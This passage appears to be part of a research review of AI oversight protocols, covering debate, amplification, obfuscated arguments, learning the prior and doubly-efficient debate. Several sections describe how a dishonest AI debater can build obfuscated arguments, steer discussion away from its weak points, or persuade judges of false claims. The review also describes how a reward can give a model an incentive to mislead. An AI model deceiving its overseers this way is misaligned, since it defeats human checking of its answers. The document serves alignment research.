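Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary placement and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate language model call for each move and gave the model only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

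Instead of a fixed number of votes, they collected answers to each step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising the chance of getting one step right to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing without an error. For a 95% chance over the whole puzzle, the required lead is 3 votes if each vote is 99.9% reliable, 8 votes at 90%, 42 at 60% and 421 at 51%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at 99.9% reliability a task a thousand times longer needs a lead about one vote larger.

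The vote has to take place at every step. Two copies that each write out thousands of moves will rarely produce exactly the same list, so a vote on whole solutions would almost never reach a decision. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each copy takes before a vote.

They ran the puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and required a lead of three votes. They also threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because those answers were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

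### Mistakes that every copy makes

The Towers of Hanoi result concerns slips, because the model received a strategy that works and could nearly always answer the question it was asked. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution and distinguish it from insight, which includes working out how to approach the problem. Their experiment is strong evidence that a tree of model calls can complete a million small steps, but it does not test Barnes's case, in which the model cannot answer some of the questions.

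Voting also depends on the copies making different mistakes. Christiano and colleagues describe the copies of X as independent, in the sense that each answers without seeing the others' work. But the copies are the same trained model, so they may all go wrong on the same question.

Meyerson and colleagues found some signs of correlated errors even in their simple task. When they ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, the model never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed only some of these cases. Step 10,241, where the correct move was to shift disk 2, took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top disk and put disk 13 on it.

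The correct answer won that vote because it was still the most common one. If only 40% of votes on a step are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when a lead of three votes is required, and less than 2% when a lead of ten is required. More voting then makes the outcome worse. In the factoring example, every copy answers no.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question or using different models so that errors are less likely to coincide. This should help when a model fails because of an odd prompt but could otherwise answer. It would not help with a question that is too hard for all the available models, such as where the factor of RSA-2048 lies.

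In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model choose how to split the problem. Some copies proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is closer to amplification, but schoolchildren learn a reliable way to split up multiplication. The paper leaves open whether some important problems have no good split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

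### Finding the right subquestions

People in an HCH tree may have trouble finding good ways to split a question because they have so little time. Someone who works on a hard problem for years uses each answer to decide what to ask next, and often discovers that an early question was the wrong one only after trying to answer it. A person in the tree who has an hour might get through only twenty questions.

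In a simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding of the problem by 10%, so twenty answers increase it by a factor of 6.7. Someone with a lifetime might ask a million questions, and even if each answer added only 0.01%, their understanding would grow by a factor of more than 10⁴³. In this model, the tree works up to a certain level of difficulty, because a person who receives perfect answers from below can still finish within the hour. Beyond that level, even perfect answers are not enough, and everyone higher in the tree relies on answers from people who have failed.

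H could ask the copies to help choose the next question. But the best question often depends on what H has just learned, so finding it may be almost as hard as solving the problem. Trying every possible way to split the problem would make the tree far too large for a model to imitate.

Information is also lost whenever people pass on their results. A branch of the tree may represent a thousand hours of work, but H receives only a short written answer. Because the people in that branch do not know the larger question, they may leave out something that matters to it. Skills that take many examples to learn are also hard to pass on in writing.

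Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the copies of X do not have to cooperate efficiently, because X can still learn from a group of ten copies that does only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another and have none of the rivalries found in human organisations. This is a good argument that a round of training can bring some improvement, but it does not show whether the improvements continue far enough to reach the hardest problems. The 2018 experiments cannot show this either, because a program supplied all the splits.

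Debate has an advantage here because a debater who already knows the answer can offer the best split at the start, while H has to find one before understanding the problem. An H who cannot find a good split may also settle for one that contains questions X cannot answer, which brings back the problem Barnes described.

### Without an opponent

Each copy of X answers its own subquestion and, unlike Alice, gains nothing from supporting a particular conclusion. No one chooses the splits to spread an error thinly over a large tree, as Alice did in the example from formal logic. An obfuscated tree can therefore arise only by accident, which should make it rarer.

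But amplification also has no Bob to dispute the conclusion. In the debate about the two pipes, Barnes could not find the faulty step, but she had a separate reason to think the conclusion was false and would have said so. H may have no such reason and may never learn that anything is wrong.

H can be instructed to do some of Bob's work. In the 2018 experiments, H returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. One task was to find the shortest route between two points in a network. When X gave the first stop on the route, H checked that it was next to the starting point. A neighbouring stop on a longer route would pass this check, so H also picked a neighbour at random, asked X which of the two was closer to the destination, and kept the closer one. Comparisons like this can correct many mistakes, as long as X can answer the question that decides between the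 two options.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version of amplification with an added overseer, Amp(M), which examines M whenever M changes. The overseer is a person who relies on M for help, so if M cannot answer a question, the overseer probably can't either.

X may also acquire an incentive to mislead. Christiano and colleagues trained X to imitate, but they expected many important applications to train it instead to maximise a reward based on the combined judgement of H and X. X would then be rewarded for any answer that H rated highly, including a wrong one whose flaw neither H nor the copies of X could find. Barnes told Filan that if AI systems can learn to persuade people of false claims, debate will certainly have this problem and amplification might too.

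## The view that this is a general limit on checking by argument

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that obfuscated arguments may set a general limit on debate and amplification. A judge cannot rely on the debaters to find the flaw in a large argument, and so should trust the argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it.

Debaters can check every leaf of a small argument, such as one with 100 leaves. Other arguments are large but robust, meaning the conclusion holds unless many leaves are false. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least one leaf in ten is false. Then 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false leaf, whether the tree has a thousand leaves or a billion. If a single false leaf can overturn the conclusion, the number of checks needed grows with the number of leaves.

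Barnes and Christiano thought debate could still be useful. Training can include far more checks than one person could make, so debate could verify arguments too large for an unaided person to understand. But those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small enough nor robust enough.

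They had hoped for a method that could draw out everything a model knows. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell people those consequences. A supervisor who knows as much as the model can reject a dangerous plan and train the model not to propose such plans.

### The human debates of 2019

The view grew out of the OpenAI debates, in which people took the place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood physics well argued over a question before a judge who knew little physics, with one of them arguing honestly. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One example is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

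Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could easily explain why.

Barnes and colleagues originally planned a statistical comparison. Debaters would write free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The researchers would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

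They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But even very capable and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not decide reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or steered the discussion away from their weak points.

Barnes and colleagues therefore set a target. Judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. The researchers would test their rules against this target, mostly in debates among themselves. By the end of 2019, a debate went as follows:

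1. Both debaters make an argument at the same time, each consisting of two to four claims.
2. Each debater objects to claims in the other's argument, or to the way the argument fits together.
3. Each debater either concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. The debate moves to one of the challenged objections, and a new round begins on that point alone.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

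The rules did not specify who chose the objection in step 4, so to be cautious the researchers let the dishonest debater choose. They told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so judges could accept anything both sides agreed on.

By December 2020, debaters could give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where a mistake is can do this several times to reach it, then win the points back at the end. A dishonest debater who keeps searching an honest argument this way finds no mistake and loses the points. The rule works only if the honest debater knows where to look. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest debater also gives up points and usually finds nothing.

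The rules also changed how debaters stated probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whichever debater gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater beats an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a score that measures how much the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. This averages to a loss of about 0.09 points per claim, so debaters do better by stating honest probabilities.

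The researchers tested iteratively and ran no controlled comparison, so they did not measure how much better judges did with a debate than without one. The 90% figure was a target. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work. The method is good at exposing weak rules, since one winning dishonest strategy is enough to show that a rule fails, but it cannot show how often such strategies would win.

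The evidence on obfuscated arguments has the same weakness. Barnes said in 2021 that she and her colleagues had written some of these arguments and assessed them by eye, but had not robustly shown that people can build them at will. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes and Christiano replied that they had not tested this systematically.

### What the judge sees

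Barnes and Christiano reported that they could apparently build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and that the arguments looked no different from honest ones. They published dishonest argument trees about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. It was unclear at the early branches which half contained the mistake, and the only easy way to find it was to examine every claim.

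A debater can build such a tree in ordinary language much as in the example from formal logic, but has to choose each new subclaim more carefully. The subclaim should be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It also has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false conclusion follows easily from them.

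For comparison, Barnes and Christiano published parts of honest trees, which already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, one gave a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the leaves, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

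The scoring rule creates demands like this. Suppose the honest debater gives a step a 99.9% chance of being right and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. A judge who is 98% sure of the step will favour the dishonest debater. The honest debater scores higher only if the judge, a layperson ruling on a claim about physics, is about 99% sure.

Small doubts about the steps of a long argument also add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose an argument has 60 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 55% chance, and at 96% per step it has a 9% chance. A dishonest debater can therefore undermine a sound argument by casting slight doubt on every step, without naming a mistake.

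As in the RSA debate, the judge faces nearly the same scene in both cases:

| | Long honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | true | false |
| What the defender says | every step is very likely to be right | every step is very likely to be right |
| What the opponent says | there is a mistake somewhere, but I cannot find it | there is a mistake somewhere, but I cannot find it |
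| What the judge finds on checking a step | it is correct | it is almost always correct |

Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that an argument of 1,000 steps is sound or that it has exactly one false step. The judge checks 20 steps at random and finds them all correct. An argument with one false step would pass these checks 98% of the time, so the judge is only 50.5% sure that the argument is sound. To be 95% sure, the judge would have to check 948 steps.

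If obfuscated arguments had some distinctive feature, judges could learn to reject them. Barnes and Christiano considered two candidates, but honest arguments can have these features too. The first is that the argument does not reflect how the debater reached its belief. An honest debater may have relied on intuition and shortcuts, and then has to construct a longer argument that the judge can follow. The second is that the argument is long and depends on every step being right, which was also true of the honest physics arguments.

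### "You would have found the flaw"

The honest debater can also reply that its opponent is capable and has searched the argument, so the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If the judge starts at even odds and believes that the opponent would find an existing flaw nine times out of ten, the judge becomes 91% sure that the argument is sound when the opponent finds none. If the opponent would find an existing flaw only once in a thousand attempts, the judge stays close to even odds.

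The judge therefore needs to know how easy the flaw would be to find, and the honest debater often cannot show this. The flaw might be hard to find, or the debater might not know how hard it would be. Even a debater who knows from long experience that mistakes in this kind of argument are easy to spot might be unable to turn that experience into steps the judge can check.

In cases less clear than the RSA example, even experts can be wrong about how thoroughly they have searched. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

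Barnes gave Filan an example of how much spotting a suspicious argument depends on knowing the subject. In mechanics, she might be suspicious of an argument that works through all the forces, because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge usually has no idea either, and an argument only has to avoid looking suspicious to the judge to pass.

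### Why bounded debaters reduce the guarantee to MA

The PSPACE theorem relies on an opponent who can steer the debate towards the flaw. If the opponent has to guess where the flaw is, a random number generator could replace them without changing the odds of finding it. That would leave one debater presenting an argument to a checker who tests randomly chosen parts of it.

In MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, Merlin supplies a proof and Arthur checks it. Merlin may have great powers, but he might be lying. If a single false step can ruin the proof, Arthur has a reasonable chance of finding it only when the number of steps is not too large compared with the number of checks he can make. For a question of length 100, he might be able to check a proof with 100³ (one million) steps, but not one with 2¹⁰⁰.

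Debate can still be useful within this limit, because a bounded model may know a short proof that the judge could never have found.

The reduction to MA is an informal argument. Barnes told Filan that it is relatively straightforward when the conclusion depends on every branch and the debaters have no idea where the flaw is, but less clear when a claim needs only one of several branches to hold. She had tried to work out the proofs but gave up, and was still not sure that she and Christiano had got everything right. A real debater may have some idea where a flaw lies, which would improve the odds of finding it.

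Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that a limit stated in terms of complexity classes might seem academic. They thought it mattered because experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not write an argument, in a reasonable time, that would make a layperson equally confident. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning compact, and they trust those concepts partly because the concepts have worked before. An argument for a layperson can't rely on the concepts or that experience, so it has to be much longer.

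A model could be in the same position. It may have learned concepts that let it answer a question quickly but don't help it find the flaw in its opponent's argument, because that argument is organised so differently. The model could defend its own answer instead, but any argument for it that people can follow may be too unwieldy for the model to check. Even if the model could find any flaw in its own argument, it may have no way to convince the judge that it could.

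### Two suggestions from readers

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend, particularly if they were just that it had solved many physics problems and felt that this approach makes things messy. The debate about whether an argument is suspicious would then run into the same difficulty as the original debate.

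This reply is persuasive when the suspicion rests only on intuition, but less so when the argument has a recognisable pattern, as in the RSA example. Experiments are needed to find out how many obfuscated arguments have such a pattern.

Another reader suggested that before the debate begins, both debaters write out detailed arguments in language the judge can understand. Each would quote from the other's text. If a passage was unsupported, the honest debater could point to it, and the opponent would have to produce the supporting sentences.

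Barnes and Christiano replied that the suggestion works, but only if the argument is short enough to write down in full. The time needed grows with the length of the argument, so debaters limited to polynomial time again reach only MA. Barnes and Christiano still called the suggestion good and close to how they imagined people would run debate in practice.

### Supervising what a model has learned from data

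Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. The other, which they had already begun to explore, was to find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying it through debate.

Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by finding patterns in data. Debate is designed for step-by-step reasoning. In Barnes's example, one debater says that an approach based on energy usually gives the right answer to a certain kind of physics problem, and the other prefers one based on forces. Both debaters are relying on a record of past problems because they have no proof.

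In principle, the debaters could argue about this record. One could state how well its approach worked on each half of the training data, and the other could dispute one of the figures. But an efficient model does not store how each of its intuitions performed on every example, so the debaters would have to go through the data again, which is also too long a computation for them.

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposed a different way to supervise this kind of knowledge. A prior is what a learner considers likely before it sees any data. Neural networks have priors because their design and training favor some patterns over others. Christiano worried that these priors differ from human ones, and that a network might therefore apply its training to new questions in ways people would not want. It might learn to give the answer that looks best to people, even when it has the information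 to give a better one.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explained a simplified version with pictures of dogs. In the labelled pictures, every husky is standing on snow. In the new pictures, which have no labels, some huskies are on grass. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", because this rule works just as well on the labelled pictures as a description of the dog. A person would find the rule absurd. People who do not know dog breeds can help a model label the new pictures as follows:

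1. People judge how plausible various written instructions for identifying breeds are. Developers train a model to predict these judgements.
2. People look at a labelled picture and a set of instructions, and say how likely the label is if the instructions are right. Developers train a model to predict these judgements as well.
3. A computer searches for the instructions that score best on both counts. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, developers collect more judgements and retrain the models.
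4. People use the best instructions to label a sample of the new pictures.
5. Developers train a final model to imitate these labels, and it labels the rest.

If z is a set of instructions, and each xᵢ is a picture with the label yᵢ, the search in step 3 looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions in advance. The sum measures how well the instructions explain all the labelled pictures. The rule about snow and the description of a husky may have equal sums, but if people find the description a hundred times more plausible, its total is log 100 higher.

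Each model imitates people on examples like those it was trained on. People decide how to apply the lessons from one set of pictures to a different kind of picture, so no network has to do this itself.

For questions harder than dog breeds, z might contain laws of physics, rules of thumb and background assumptions about the world. Developers would go through the training data once to find z, and debaters could then refer to it. A debate could end at a reasoning step that the judge can check or at something in z that people have learned from the data. In the dispute over physics problems, the debaters would look up in z when to use energy and when to use forces.

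### The difficulty of writing the knowledge down

It is unclear what form z should take. If z is text, it may be too long for anyone to read, and searching through possible texts is hard. Some knowledge is also difficult to put into words. Barnes pointed out that describing everything an image model knows would take an extremely long text, and that it is even less clear how to write instructions about protein folding that people could follow.

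Barnes also considered using a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People would not have to understand every calculation, but the notes could be wrong. If a note described a snow detector as a husky detector, the network would still do just as well on the labelled pictures. The hope is that people would give such a network a low plausibility score when they saw that its "husky detector" ignored ears, tail and fur. Barnes told Filan about a related problem, which is that instructions to copy the output of a large neural network would perform very well but leave people trusting a model they do not understand.

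Christiano originally imagined that z could be much larger than a neural network, with another model giving people access to it piece by piece. Some answers may need only a small part of z, but judging whether z as a whole is plausible would bring back the problem he was trying to avoid, because people would have to rely on debate or amplification to find any bad passages. In a later comment on his post, he wrote that he had moved away from this idea and now expected z to look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network, the numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. He said that finding such a z "seems really hard" and might only restate the original problem.

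Rare failures would remain even with a good z. A commenter imagined a model that is trained on N human answers, is then used to produce 10N more answers, and has a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. The chance of a catastrophic answer during training is about 10%, but the chance of at least one during use is about 63%. Christiano agreed that his method could assure only the average quality of the answers, and that rare failures would need other safeguards. He thought the method was still progress, because without the knowledge in z people could not tell whether a given answer was good.

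Barnes described imitative generalisation as more a research proposal than an algorithm. In the 2021 interview, she said she and Christiano did not yet have a version that seemed likely to work. She was no longer working on debate by then. Christiano had moved to the Alignment Research Center by December 2021, when Filan interviewed him.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) reviewed the proposal and found that its central question, how to define, build and use z, was still open. Irving had also concluded by April 2022 that z would probably be a network's weights. If so, the review suggested, the proposal might reduce to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Barnes had already compared the proposal to Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which people study what a model has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without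 running the model to make decisions.

Even if people could read z, the original model might also act on knowledge that z doesn't contain. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said that one way to safety would be to restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. He thought this would require something like a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

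## The view that the whole computation should be written out

Bob misses the flaw in a long argument because he cannot do the work needed to find it. If he can, the length of the argument hardly matters. Several protocols therefore cover only computations that the debaters can carry out in full and write down step by step.

### Two servers and a referee

Cryptographers studied this case before anyone applied it to AI. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client who hands a long computation to rented servers it doesn't trust. The client gives the same program and input to at least two servers and gets the right answer as long as one of them is honest, even if it doesn't know which.

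If two servers return the same answer, the client accepts it. If they return different answers, the client looks for the first step on which they differ:

1. Each server has run the whole program and can commit to its exact state after any step.
2. The client asks both servers for the state at the halfway point. If the two states match, the disagreement starts in the second half. If they differ, it starts in the first half.
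3. The client repeats this on the chosen half until only one step is left. The servers agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it.
4. The client carries out this step and sees which server is wrong.

A computation of 2³⁰ steps, a little over a billion, takes 30 rounds.

A program's state may fill gigabytes, so servers can commit to it with a hash, a short string calculated from the state. With a good hash function, finding two states with the same hash is infeasible. If a server builds the hash as a tree, it can later reveal one small piece of the state and prove that the piece belongs to the committed state. The client then needs to read only the pieces that the disputed step uses.

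This is the same halving search as in a debate about a long computation, except that the honest server has run every step, so it never has to guess the correct state at the halfway point. A dishonest server cannot give a vague description and fill in the details later, as Alice could in the Turing machine example. *Refereed delegation of computation* reports that the protocol is practical with real cloud servers and efficient for both the servers and the client.

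### A full transcript and one disputed step

The client in that protocol can carry out any single step. But some steps in the work people want from AI systems are questions of human judgement, such as whether a contract clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate for such tasks. An honest debater must be able to win with little more computation than the task itself takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the judge must need only a few human answers.

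The task is a program with T steps, which in practice could be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Alice claims that the program's answer is yes, and Bob disputes this:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step. Where the program calls for human judgement, she writes what she predicts a person would say.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
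3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question.

If the correct answer is no, Alice must have written at least one wrong step. Bob can find one by running the program himself and comparing the two transcripts. The first entry where they differ must be a mistake, because everything before it is correct. If the correct answer is yes and Alice has been honest, any step Bob names will pass the check.

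Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version that uses the halving search, so Alice never has to write out the full transcript. The table below lists the resources required, leaving out constant factors. S is the amount of memory the program uses, and l is the length of a question to a person.

| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
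| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | a fixed number |

When T is a million steps, log₂ T is about 20. The number of human answers is the same for a million steps as for a thousand.

Developers would collect those answers only during training. Once the model is in use, Alice and Bob still debate, but no people take part, and users rely on Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

The protocol also works when the task is to find something, such as a plan that achieves a goal. Alice first presents her solution, and then the debate is about the program that checks it. If the solution is bad, a correct run of that program would reject it, so Alice has to falsify a step to make it pass. The theorem assumes that Alice already has the solution and does not count the work of finding it.

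An obfuscated argument can't succeed here, because Bob can find even one subtle mistake among a million steps with about as much computation as it takes to run the program once.

### Questions on which people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem in which the oracle picks a person at random and returns that person's answer.

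Their example is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies, on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. A researcher gives a model these instructions:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
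3. Combine the results using a random effects model, which allows the effect of caffeine to differ from study to study.
4. Look for reasons why the results differ.

Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement. Suppose Alice writes down a 75% probability that a person would see a clear flaw in one of the studies, but the program can't continue without a yes or a no. Each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum, and the entry is "yes" if the result is 0.75 or less. As long as one debater picks at random, the other cannot influence the outcome.

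Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks a sample of people whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the transcript decides the winner. Under this protocol the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

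The researcher could also ask the model to write the plan itself, justify each step and carry it out. Alice then presents the plan and its justification as her solution, and the program checks the justification before it carries out the plan.

The theorem requires a limit on how much small errors can add up. If no probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must be off by less than K × δ, where K is a number that depends on the program. Without this limit, Alice could change every probability by an amount too small for any survey to detect, and over a million steps these changes could add up to a different result. Later protocols rely on a similar property, called stability.

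The number of human answers grows with K². A program with T steps always meets the condition if K is about as large as T, but the judge would then need more answers than the program has steps. The protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a program with a million steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics to show what the condition rules out. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each recorded answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. These errors will hardly change the share of yes answers, but there is a 43% chance that they will change whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for a statistic like the second one is almost meaningless when the data come from people.

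The theorem does not show that the protocol is practical. Even with K equal to 1, the judge in the published version must collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step, because the survey has to detect an error of about one part in 600 in Alice's probability. The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, uses different constants. In the caffeine example, a hundred raters would usually be enough to tell 75% from 60%, but that many would miss the small changes that the proof has to rule out.

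### Computations too long for people to follow

Both theorems cover only computations that a person could check by reading the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a very capable AI system may do things for which no transcript of feasible length would make sense to a person. If the protocol instead lets debaters argue about transcripts too long to write out, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides list obfuscated arguments as future work.

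The slides also list bias in human judgement. A debater could look for questions that people consistently get wrong. If most raters miss a certain statistical flaw, Alice can cite a study with that flaw, and Bob loses if he objects.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post from the same team, discusses how serious the limit on length is. Human judgement and whatever an AI system does are both computations. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held assumption in computer science, one kind of computer can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. There should therefore be a version of the AI's computation that is only polynomially longer and consists of steps people can judge.

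A polynomial increase in length can still make a computation far too long. If the number of steps had to be cubed, a computation that takes an AI system 100,000 steps would take 10¹⁵ steps in a form that people could judge. The team gives the example of a model that has learned a rule of thumb from its training data. The model can apply the rule quickly, but a justification that people could check might be about as long as the training set. Barnes and Christiano had the same worry about knowledge a model learns from data.

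### A second oracle

To study this case, the team added a second oracle to their model, the AI oracle, which represents the debaters' learned rules of thumb. The human oracle can now answer yes, no or "I don't know". The AI oracle gives the same answer as the human oracle whenever that answer is yes or no, and it also answers some questions that the human oracle cannot.

The judge can check the AI oracle's answers only if the two oracles are connected. The model therefore assumes that a known program can break any question to the AI oracle into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

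Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps with the AI oracle, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps for people. A full transcript for people would have a million steps. The debaters could try to avoid writing it:

1. Alice writes out the 1,000 steps that use the AI oracle.
2. Bob disputes one of them.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 steps for people.
4. Bob disputes one of those, and the judge checks it.

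Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. The savings are much larger with more levels, each with an AI oracle slightly more capable than the one below. Four levels of 1,000 steps take 4,000 steps instead of 10¹².

The plan fails even with two levels, because the AI oracle can answer "I don't know". In the worst case it gives this answer to all 1,000 of Alice's questions, and she writes yes or no for each one anyway. One of her entries is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that Alice is claiming knowledge she does not have, but the rules require him to dispute a particular step. To find the wrong one, he would have to expand all 1,000 steps, which brings the total back to a million.

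Alice does this in the RSA debate when she claims that range after range contains no prime factor. She could not safely make such a claim with a single oracle, because Bob could work out the right answer to every step.

### Planted problems

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that Bob expose Alice's false claim of knowledge by testing her on similar problems. In the factoring case, Bob picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a prime factor in a certain range. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy confidently says there is no such factor but one of Bob's primes lies in that range, he can show that prime to the judge.

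A problem with a hidden solution of this kind is called a trapdoor problem. The proposal changes the recursive debate as follows:

1. Alice writes out her transcript.
2. Bob either disputes a step or puts a trapdoor problem to a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate.
3. If the copy claims to know the answer, Bob may move the debate to this problem. His hidden solution lets him win if the copy was wrong.
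4. If the copy says that it doesn't know, Bob must go back and dispute a step in Alice's transcript.

The proposal works only if Bob can create trapdoor problems, for the kind of question under debate, that Alice cannot tell from the real ones. For example, if Bob chooses his primes in a slightly unusual way, Alice may notice and say "I don't know" only to the planted problems.

The team found a counterexample to the idea that Bob can always create such puzzles. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to an input. In a puzzle used by Bitcoin and similar systems, a solver is given a string x and must find a second string w such that the hash of x and w together meets a fixed target, such as being all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w with one calculation, but the only known way to find one is trial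 and error. To plant such a puzzle, Bob would need an x and a w that meet the target, and finding even one such pair is infeasible.

Planting becomes easy if the puzzle is changed slightly to include the target, so that the task is to find a w that gives the hash y for a given x. Bob can choose x and w at random, calculate their hash and announce the result as y. Nobody who sees only x and y can tell that he chose w first.

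The difference is that Bob can choose the target after choosing the solution. People can plant solutions in other well-known hard problems in the same way. One such problem is to find a group of people in a large network who all know each other. A puzzle-setter can choose the group first and then connect its members.

The team also considered whether a general condition on the questions would always allow planting. Suppose every type of problem came up about as often as its opposite, in which the rule for a correct solution is reversed. Bob could then make up a problem and a candidate solution and check whether the candidate is correct. If it is, he uses the problem, and if it isn't, he uses the opposite problem, which the candidate solves.

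This fails because the opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. A computer can quickly decide whether a network has a route of at most 50 stops between two points. The opposite problem is to decide whether it has a route of more than 50 stops that never visits a point twice, and no efficient general method is known. Under the proposed condition, debaters would have to solve problems that no one can feasibly solve.

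A commenter raised the more basic objection that the copy of Alice can say "I don't know" to every planted problem. The rules then send Bob back to her transcript, where he has to guess as before. The reply was that her repeated "I don't know" should count as evidence that she can't answer the questions in her transcript either, but only if someone can show that the two sets of questions are about equally hard. The team did not know how to state that assumption in a useful form, and said they had a different protocol with better properties.

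Another commenter suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in special circumstances, because the error has to be spread over many leaves. The reply gave the search for a best option as a weak case. Alice may stop early and present the best option she has found, knowing that more work could turn up a better one. Bob can often beat her by working longer, and the judge can see whether the answer changes when one side gets more computing power. Factoring is different because the search gives no partial results before it finds a factor. If large gaps of this kind occur only in problems with some recognisable structure, a protocol might be able to use that structure, but the team had no proof that they do.

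### A proof without an opponent

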